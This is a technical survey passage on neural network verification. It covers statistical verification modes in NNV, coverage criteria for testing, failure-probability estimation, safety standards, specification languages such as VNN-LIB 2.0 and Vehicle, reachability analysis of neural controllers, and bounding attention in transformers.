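NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, normally passes star sets through a network. It also has a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method for predicting ranges, which it had already used in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Its Python successor, n2v, offers a similar mode. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

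1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed inputs, such as the uniform one.
2. Run the network on some random inputs, and record the average and the typical spread of each output.
3. Run it on m fresh inputs. Score each by its largest distance from the average on any output, relative to that output's spread.
4. Sort the scores, pick one near the top, and draw a box around the average that extends that far.

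The guarantee has two levels, confidence and coverage. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,230 fresh inputs. With at least 99.9% confidence, the resulting set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the chosen distribution. A sample of 9,230 is the smallest that gives both figures when the second-highest score sets the size of the box. The sampled inputs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the future inputs the guarantee describes.

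For the small network, the method gives a range of about −0.67 to 2.00, which is below the limit of 2.5. If the limit were 1.9999, the input (1, 0) would violate it, but only about one input in 40,000 would. In about 79% of runs, 9,230 uniform samples would all miss the violation, and the method would report that the property holds.

A box fits poorly when a network has many outputs. A segmentation network, for instance, scores every class at every pixel. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of NNV's documentation, describes a tighter method. It trains a small ReLU network to approximate the large one, computes a sound output set for the small network, uses conformal inference only for the difference between the two networks, and adds the two resulting sets. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) that this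 failed when the perturbation had too many dimensions, because NNV ran out of time or memory on the small network. They replaced the small network with a convex hull around sampled outputs, which needs no training.

Hashemi and colleagues also argue that smoothing is poorly suited to segmentation, because each pixel's certificate adds its own chance of error. For an image of 256 by 512 pixels, which has 131,072 labels, keeping the total chance of error at 0.001 requires an α of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per label. With 100 noisy copies, this reduces the largest radius that can be certified from 1.50σ to 0.95σ. With 100,000 copies, the reduction is only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ, so the objection matters mainly when samples are few. A conformal score avoids the problem by covering all outputs at once.

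Tumlin and colleagues tested the conformal mode on three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, a small object detector. The mode returned "unsat" for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. The detector was too large for NNV's sound analysis, but in the 2026 competition another tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 66 of the TinyYOLO benchmark's 72 properties deterministically.

Other statistical bounds can replace the conformal one. *SAVER* (2024) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample's distribution and the true one. In its standard form, the inequality requires about 3.8 million samples for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed gap.

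### Does a statistical guarantee count as verification?

The methods differ in what they cover as well as in their chance of error.

| Method | Subject of the guarantee | Inputs covered | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic verifier | The original network | Every allowed input | None, in exact arithmetic |
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier | Every input within the ℓ2 radius | At most α per certificate |
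| Conformal inference | The original network | A stated share of inputs from a chosen distribution | At most a stated level per set |

Li and colleagues' definition allows a probabilistic verifier to certify a non-robust input only with a small, preset probability. Smoothing meets this definition for g. Conformal inference doesn't meet it for the original network. With the limit of 1.9999, for example, the property is false, yet most runs accept it. Conformal inference instead establishes a property of nearly all inputs from one distribution. This can be useful when the disturbance is random, such as sensor noise with a known distribution, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can pick the rare input that the sample missed.

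Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal set is not an over-approximation and may omit some outputs, and they place probabilistic verification between exact methods and testing. They argue that its computation time depends on how long the network takes to run, so it can give some guarantee where sound analysis gives none. But the tool still returns "unsat", which other verifiers use to report a proof about every input.

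The competition's scoring doesn't distinguish between the two meanings either. Ladner and colleagues report one count of verified properties per tool, and a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. A tool that guesses "unsat" therefore gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations and may answer "unsat" when it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Neither NNV nor n2v had an incorrect result in 2026, but this shows only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to their answers.

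In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three papers in control and robotics misused conformal guarantees to certify safety. When each test has only two possible results, safe or unsafe, a conformal method predicts a set of results. It can reach its guaranteed confidence by sometimes predicting "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but uninformative. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a particular prediction of "safe" is reliable. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, the kind of bound that smoothing uses for pA.

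They don't discuss NNV or n2v, whose scores measure distances, but the objection still limits how a user should read those tools' answers. If more than 0.1% of inputs from the chosen distribution led to unsafe outputs, Tumlin and colleagues' settings would produce a false "unsat" in at most 0.1% of runs. This error rate applies to the procedure and is fixed before sampling. It doesn't mean that any single "unsat" is 99.9% likely to be correct.

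Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use the term in yet another sense. They also assume that the inputs follow a probability distribution, but they compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe.

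## Testing and safety assurance

A proof or a statistical guarantee covers one property of one network. Whoever approves an aircraft or a car has to judge the whole product, usually from an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is why Huang and colleagues cover testing and interpretability as well as verification.

A proof that a collision-avoidance network reports "clear of conflict" for distant aircraft would be one piece of evidence in such a case. The manufacturer would also need evidence from outside the network that its engineers chose the right threshold for "distant", that the sensors measure distance correctly, and that the aircraft runs the same weights the verifier analysed. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) add that safety assurance needs regulated processes and clear accountability.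 They recommend formal verification mainly for safety-critical and security-critical systems, because it takes a lot of computation.

Explanations help investigators understand a failure, but many explanation methods are heuristic, and a small change to the input can change the explanation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a stricter kind, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. In the small network, x1 = 0 explains y ≤ 1 in this sense, because y then equals the absolute value of x2. A verifier can check such an explanation like any other property.

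Testing scales to larger networks than formal verification does, but it doesn't prove that a property holds. Researchers proposed coverage criteria to help testers decide when they have tested enough.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. It is nearly useless for neural networks because almost every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input gave 100% code coverage on most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

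neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons),

where the tester chooses the threshold t.

With t = 0, the single test (0.5, 0) covers both hidden neurons of the small network, because h1 and h2 are both 0.5. At that input, y is 1. If the limit on y were 1.9, a tester who stopped there, at 100% coverage, would miss the violation at (1, 0), where y is 2.

DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an input by gradient steps to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 models with 132,057 neurons in total, at an average of about one per second on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made a steering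 network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

These results don't show that coverage found the errors, because DeepXplore also searched for inputs on which the networks disagreed. It can't detect an error that all the networks share.

Later criteria are finer. k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range on the training data into k intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach. If both hidden neurons of the small network ranged from 0 to 2 in training and k is 4, the five tests in the first section reach six of the eight intervals, or 75%. Surprise coverage measures how much a test's activations differ from those of the training data, and requires tests at many levels of difference. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that measures six criteria, including one adapted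 from avionics.

### The criterion from avionics

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds when an aircraft is both low and descending. Three tests are enough: one with the aircraft low and descending, one with it low but not descending, and one with it descending but not low.

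*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts this idea by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. In one version, sign-sign coverage, each such pair of neurons needs two tests between which the first neuron's input changes sign, the other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and the second neuron changes sign as a result.

The small network can't satisfy this criterion at all, because y is never negative and so never changes sign. Subtracting 1 from the output solves that problem, and three tests then give full coverage:

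| Test | Input to first neuron | Input to second neuron | y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The first two tests cover the first neuron, and the first and third tests cover the second neuron. But y never exceeds 1.2 in these tests, so they would also miss the violation of the 1.9 limit.

The analogy with avionics is also weak because nobody writes requirements for individual neurons. Avionics developers derive their tests from written requirements, then measure coverage to find code that no requirement accounts for. A developer who finds an uncovered neuron can't tell from it which requirement needs another test.

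### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that generated the tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the link between coverage and faults on a larger scale. They tested 64 combinations of eight networks (six image classifiers and two steering networks), two attacks (one of them PGD) and four activation thresholds. They added to each attack a term that rewards activity spread evenly across neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

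Each successful attack counted as a detected defect. Coverage had a strong positive correlation (at least 0.7) with the defect rate in only 2 of the 64 combinations, and a negative correlation in 33.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but their figures better support the weaker claim that coverage is an unreliable guide. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight correlations were between −0.08 and 0.10, and the other was −0.38. For one network, five of the eight were between 0.52 and 0.59. The average attack success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the weight on the extra term rose from 0 to 100,000, but some fall was likely because the attack was optimized for two goals at once.

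Raising coverage also had side effects. In one MNIST experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8, a digit whose images already activated more neurons than those of other digits. When they ran DeepXplore and a similar tool on driving scenes, many of the resulting images were completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels.

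Tests on unaltered images gave similar results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment that counted each cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault. On four small networks, with samples of 100 to 1,000 images, neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in 2 of 20 settings, where about one would be expected by chance. Geometric diversity, which measures how varied the images in a sample are, had more consistent but still modest correlations of 0.25 to 0.39.

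*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 empirical studies and found the evidence mostly discouraging. Some of the studies found that surprise coverage tracked errors. But gradient attacks found more errors than coverage-guided generators, and retraining a network with added tests that raised coverage did not necessarily make it more robust.

### Replies from researchers who use coverage

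Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the existing criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test suite. Their replacement, NLC, measures how widely a layer's outputs vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the ImageNet tests changed it by up to 10.42%.

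Kim and colleagues also defend coverage in general, arguing that it differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test suite of only adversarial examples might reveal many faults but leave ordinary cases untested, so there is no reason to expect it to have high coverage. They add that most evaluations count only adversarial examples as faults and leave out others, such as programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings.

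Both points are reasonable, and Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise don't call neuron coverage useless. They note that code coverage may not track defects in ordinary software either. But if coverage need not track faults, a high score can't support Huang and colleagues' intuition that it makes undetected bugs less likely, which weakens the case for coverage as safety evidence. A low score may still point to behaviour that nobody has tested.

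### Estimating the probability of failure

An assurance case often needs to show how likely a failure is in operation, which coverage can't measure. Aviation regulators usually require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Estimating a rate that low by plain simulation, with a standard error of 10%, would take about 100 billion simulated hours.

Kochenderfer and colleagues teach importance sampling as a faster method in *Algorithms for Validation*. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the distribution expected in operation, the estimate from n samples is

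(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the samples x that fail.

In the small network, with the limit of 1.9999 from the previous section, about one input in 40,000 fails if p is uniform on the square. Plain sampling needs about 4 million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%. If x1 is instead drawn only from between 0.999 and 1, and x2 is drawn as before, about 5% of runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then 0.05 × 0.0005 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000. Reaching the same accuracy this way takes about 1,900 runs.

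The method gives a wrong answer if q excludes some of the failures. If the tester also drew x2 only from positive values, the estimate would be half the true probability, and the tester could not detect the mistake from the samples. On a real system, nobody knows in advance where all the failures are. Adaptive versions move q towards the failures found so far, so they can miss a separate group of failures.

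Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of estimating the probability of failure. It runs the system in a simulator and chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, looks for the sequence that ends in failure and has the highest total log-probability. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, this means minimising the sum of their squares, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Ten gusts of one standard deviation have a sum of 10, while a single gust of four has a sum of 16. The ten moderate gusts therefore have about 20 times the probability density, and the search ranks them higher if both sequences cause a failure.

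Both methods need only a simulator, so they can handle a complete aircraft or car that no verifier could analyse. Engineers can also check whether the failure that adaptive stress testing finds is realistic. But neither method proves that a system is safe, and the results depend on how well the simulator and the assumed distribution match real conditions.

### What standards and regulators ask for

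Standards bodies recommend formal verification of neural networks in some settings, but they don't generally require it. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, name three documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems:

- ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, published in 2023, is a full international standard on using formal methods to assess robustness.
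- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements.

All three are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

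According to Fink and colleagues, these documents also recommend a way to arrive at a property worth proving. A safety engineer derives high-level requirements from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns them into concrete limits, and a formal-methods expert translates those limits into input for a verifier. The team often has to repeat these steps several times. The written record of the steps can help show, in an assurance case, that the team proved the right property.

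In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, including checks on its data and training. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on how formal methods could contribute, using the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. The report is exploratory and EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is guidance, so neither is binding. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which included acceptable means of compliance. Applicants can generally propose alternatives to such means, so listing formal verification among them would not be enough to make it compulsory.

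Newcomb and Ochoa found limited real-world validation in the studies they reviewed. Some industries also have no way yet to approve neural networks for safety systems. Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks in plant safety systems, whether or not the networks have been formally verified.

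## What is specified: properties beyond image robustness, and control systems

Before a verifier can prove a requirement, someone has to turn it into a precondition and a postcondition. Most research on image classifiers avoids this work by choosing local robustness, which a program can specify for each labelled image, given a radius. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls such properties geometric, because they depend on the distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean.

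Developers would like a specification to cover every image the network will receive in use, but nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. They usually specify small regions around the images in a data set instead. If the data set contains a photograph of a cat, a new photograph of the same cat from another angle will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions.

### The collision-avoidance properties

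Global properties are easier to write when each input measures something. The five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Each network scores five pieces of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. One property from the Reluplex experiment is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Its full specification is:

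- **Precondition:** the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's is at least 960.
- **Postcondition:** the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

The numerical precondition covers fewer situations than the English sentence, so someone who read only the sentence would think the proof covered more than it does. Headings run from −π to π, and at both ends the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. A heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12, but the precondition excludes it. The precondition also excludes an aircraft 1,400 feet away.

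A specification can also be too strict. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

These preconditions describe wide boxes, over which a network's outputs are hard to bound. Tumlin and colleagues ran 20 queries on the head-on property. Interval bounds from a commercial MathWorks library proved none of them, while star sets in NNV proved 10. Each tool found three violations.

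### Properties that compare several runs

A relational property compares two or more runs. Monotonicity means that raising a certain input never lowers the output. For example, a credit score must not fall because the applicant's income rises. Equivalence means that two networks, such as an original and its compressed copy, give nearly the same outputs for the same input.

Global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same label. A classifier that uses more than one label on a connected set of inputs can't satisfy this, because some such pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. A weaker version, confidence-based robustness, allows the label to change only near the boundary.

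The small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotonic in x1 but not in x2, since y falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0 with x1 fixed at 0. To prove monotonicity in x1, a verifier can use two copies of the network, one with input (x1, x2) and output y, the other with input (x1′, x2) and output y′, where x1′ ≥ x1. It must show that y′ − y is never negative.

Bounding each copy separately does not prove the property. Linear bound propagation gives y ≤ x1 + 2 and, with lower slopes of 1/2, y′ ≥ x1′. The difference y′ − y is then at least x1′ − x1 − 2, which can be as low as −2. But each neuron's input in the second copy is at least as large as in the first, and ReLU never decreases, so each neuron's output is at least as large too. Comparing the copies neuron by neuron therefore proves the property.

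Fairness properties are relational as well. Tumlin and colleagues tested two kinds on networks trained with census data. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. Individual fairness, as they tested it, also lets the other inputs vary within a radius. They report the share of people for whom NNV proved the property:

| Network | Counterfactual | Individual, radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.10 |
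|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers (16 and 8 neurons) | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| One hidden layer (50 neurons) | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |

At the largest radius, verifying the second network took 99 seconds per person, compared with 0.72 seconds for the counterfactual test. But the counterfactual test doesn't need a verifier if the sensitive attribute has only two values, because you can run the network once with each value for each person and compare the results. The test also can't detect a network that infers the attribute from other inputs, since those stay fixed.

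### VNN-LIB, the language of queries

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB supported only one network with one input and one output, so it could not express the monotonicity query directly. Users first had to merge the two copies of the network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then can't share bounds between the copies, and that the file it verifies is not the one that runs in the product. Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible dialects. Users also had no way to state whether numbers were real or floating-point.

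Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a replacement that fixes these problems. After a line giving the version number, the monotonicity query for the small network is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
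(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= X[0] U[0]) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. "equal-to f" means that both names refer to the same network. The last line is the negated property, so "unsat" proves monotonicity. For two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, the user writes "isomorphic-to" instead.

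The type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding, while "float32" requires it to follow the floating-point arithmetic that the network will use. A version 2.0 query can also constrain hidden layers and express nonlinear conditions by multiplying variables.

In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of the language. Ladner and colleagues list four others, all in the extended track, that needed version 2.0. These cover monotonic and isomorphic versions of ACAS Xu, a cruise controller with nonlinear terms, and a model with several kinds of input. They make up 200 of the 3,618 instances, so the competition still mostly tests the older kinds of property.

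### From metres to vectors

VNN-LIB queries constrain the numbers that enter and leave a network, while an engineer's requirements concern positions, speeds, switches and the like. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this difference the embedding gap. For example, if a network receives "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, a query that allows only those two values forces the solver to split into cases, and the cases multiply when there are many such inputs. The usual shortcut is to allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof over that range still covers both 0 and 1, but the solver may instead return a violation at 0.97, a value that represents neither "yes" nor "no".

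Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a specification language that tries to bridge this gap. In their example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, both rescaled from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The proof that the car never leaves the road has three parts:

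1. In Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, they proved that the car stays on the road with any controller that meets one condition: if s and r are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, then |c + 2s − r| < 1.25.
2. The Vehicle compiler translated this condition into queries about the rescaled inputs.
3. The verifier Marabou proved that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

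The condition is sufficient because 2s − r predicts the car's next position if its velocity and the wind stay the same. Sensor errors can make this prediction wrong by up to 0.75 metres, and changes in the wind can add up to another metre. The car therefore ends the step less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre and stays on the road. Its next reading is less than 3.25 metres from the centre, so the same argument applies to the following step.

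For the second part, let x0 and x1 be the rescaled readings, so that s = 8x0 − 4 and r = 8x1 − 4. A violation requires 16x0 − 8x1 + c to be at most 2.75 or at least 5.25, with x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer can judge whether 3.25 metres is the right limit, but would probably not notice a mistake in 0.09375.

The compiler can also turn the same specification into a loss function for training, though this doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it. Vehicle can't prove anything that Marabou can't, so it rejects nonlinear constraints. Vehicle also treats the network as a function on real numbers. Agda accepts Marabou's result through Vehicle without checking it, although the proof fails if someone later changes the network file. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example and say the approach doesn't easily apply to vision or language, which lack clear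 definitions of correct behaviour.

### Controllers in a loop

The proof for the car needed a condition on a single step that guaranteed safety at every later step. For many systems nobody has found one, so tools follow the system through time instead. They alternate between the controller and the plant, which is the physical system it controls:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
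2. Bound the controller's outputs over that set.
3. Bound every state the plant can pass through before the next control decision, with the controller's output held constant.
4. Check those states against the property, then repeat from step 2 with the set of states at the end of the interval.

Each bound may be slightly too wide, and the excess feeds into the next round. Suppose the plant adds the controller's output u to its state x, and the controller is a network with two ReLUs, u = ReLU(−x)/2 − ReLU(x)/2. This equals −x/2, so the true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

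Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated. It bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, so the state bound grows by half at each step and exceeds 57 after ten steps. A zonotope preserves most of the relation between x and u. Its only error comes from the two unstable ReLUs, and its bound shrinks by a quarter at each step, to 0.056 after ten steps. Splitting the initial set at zero makes both ReLUs stable, which makes the zonotope's result exact.

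Real plants usually follow differential equations, which adds another source of error. Many tools enclose the solution in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error.

### The 2026 results for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify systems whose state changes over time, and it has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table gives some results for three of the tools.

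| System and property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front slows down | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane: stay within position and angle limits for 2 s | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold a given altitude within 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
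| Robot with ordinary training: avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| The same robot task, with training on sets of states | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit that depends on distance | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | Proved for a smaller initial set | Unknown | No result |

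Together, the tools proved or refuted the properties in 10 of the 12 benchmarks, although one of these involved a simplified pilot. The docking and CartPole benchmarks remain unsolved for their full sets of initial states. For CartPole, CORA reduced the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the initial set's volume.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that CartPole is hard because its controller acts so often. It acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool must analyse 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control. They attribute the difficulty of docking to its property, the only nonlinear one in the competition. CORA's bounds on the docking spacecraft's position also grew rapidly, even though simulated runs looked stable.

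None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers that verifiers analyse in isolation. As with image classifiers, the training method made a large difference. CROWN-Reach split the robot's initial set into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller but 25 for the one trained on sets of states.

The VerticalCAS benchmark uses a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its full property covers every acceleration a pilot might choose in response, but the tools simplified the pilot to a fixed rule, such as always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Under that rule, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for one of four initial climb rates and found near-collisions for the other three. The worst choice at one step may not be the worst over ten steps, so the one proof doesn't cover every choice a pilot could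 make.

The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller violated a property that the other three tools had proved. The network was the same in both cases, so a proof about a controller also depends on the timing of the control loop.

### Neural Lyapunov certificates

Following a system for 10 seconds doesn't prove how it will behave afterward, but a proof using a Lyapunov function can cover all future time. The function assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target state. At every other state, V(x) is positive and decreases with each step. For the halving system above, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves it. A network can compute this V as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

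For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to act as V and then use a verifier to search for a state from which V doesn't decrease. The query combines the controller, the plant and V but covers only one time step, so errors don't accumulate. The proof must also show that the system can't leave the region where the verifier checked V. V and its decrease are both nearly zero close to the target, so verifiers often exclude a small area around it. The proof then shows that the state gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

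VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind. One has 80 queries about a Lyapunov network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The other has 12 networks that serve as certificates for control systems, each with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. If the verifier rejects a candidate V, the controller may still be stable, because a different V might work.

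## Transformers and language models

Large language models have billions of parameters and take text as input, whereas the controllers in the previous section have fewer than a thousand neurons and take measurements such as distances and speeds. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. The output of attention is hard to bound because attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input.

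### What makes attention hard to bound

A transformer turns each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) into a vector called an embedding. An attention layer multiplies each embedding by three fixed matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then updates each token in three steps:

1. Give every token j the score s(j) = q·k(j)/√d, where q is the query of the token being updated, k(j) is the key of token j, and d is the length of these vectors.
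2. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(s(j)) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens.
3. Output the average of all the tokens' values, using these weights.

An affine layer multiplies its input by constants, but steps 1 and 3 multiply two quantities that an attacker can change at the same time. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers, calls this cross-nonlinearity. Softmax is also difficult because raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token.

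A verifier that uses linear bounds has to enclose each product between planes. Write q⁻ and q⁺ for the lowest and highest values of q, and k⁻ and k⁺ for those of k. Because (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) can't be negative, multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺.

This bound is exact when q = q⁻ or k = k⁺, but loose at the opposite corner. The inequality (q⁺ − q)(k − k⁻) ≥ 0 gives a second upper bound, qk ≤ k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻, which is exact on the other two edges. The 2020 verifier always uses the first bound.

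Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would be tighter, but the result is no longer linear, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) avoid this in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* by writing the minimum with a ReLU, since min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B). The usual lower line for a ReLU then allows any mixture of the two planes, and an optimiser can choose the mixture much as α-CROWN chooses slopes. Their method gave tighter results than the 2020 approach for most of the 1,400 robustness queries on ten text classifiers.

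### One attention step by hand

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and each embedding is a single number. An attacker can set A's embedding x anywhere between −1 and 1. A has the query x, the key −x and the value 2. B has the key 0 and the value 1.

When the layer updates A, the scores are −x² for A and 0 for B. A's score is between −1 and 0, so its weight is between 0.27 and 0.5. The output is 1 plus that weight, so it is between 1.27 and 1.5.

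For example, a query q might equal x and a key k might equal −x, where x ranges from −1 to 1. Their product is −x², so its true maximum is 0. A linear verifier can bound the product from above with either of two planes. The first, q − k + 1, equals 2x + 1 and can reach 3. The second, k − q + 1, equals 1 − 2x and can also reach 3. Averaging the two gives an upper bound of 1, the same as interval arithmetic.

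The verifier loses more precision if it bounds the two softmax weights separately, because the bounds then allow both weights to take their highest values at once. The table shows how the losses add up.

| Method | Score of A | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One plane, weights bounded separately | [−1, 3] | [0.59, 2.64] |
| Mixed planes, weights bounded separately | [−1, 1] | [0.81, 2.19] |
| Mixed planes, weights bounded together | [−1, 1] | [1.27, 1.73] |
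| Exact range | [−1, 0] | [1.27, 1.50] |

The upper bounds in the first two rows are impossible, since an average of 2 and 1 can't exceed 2.

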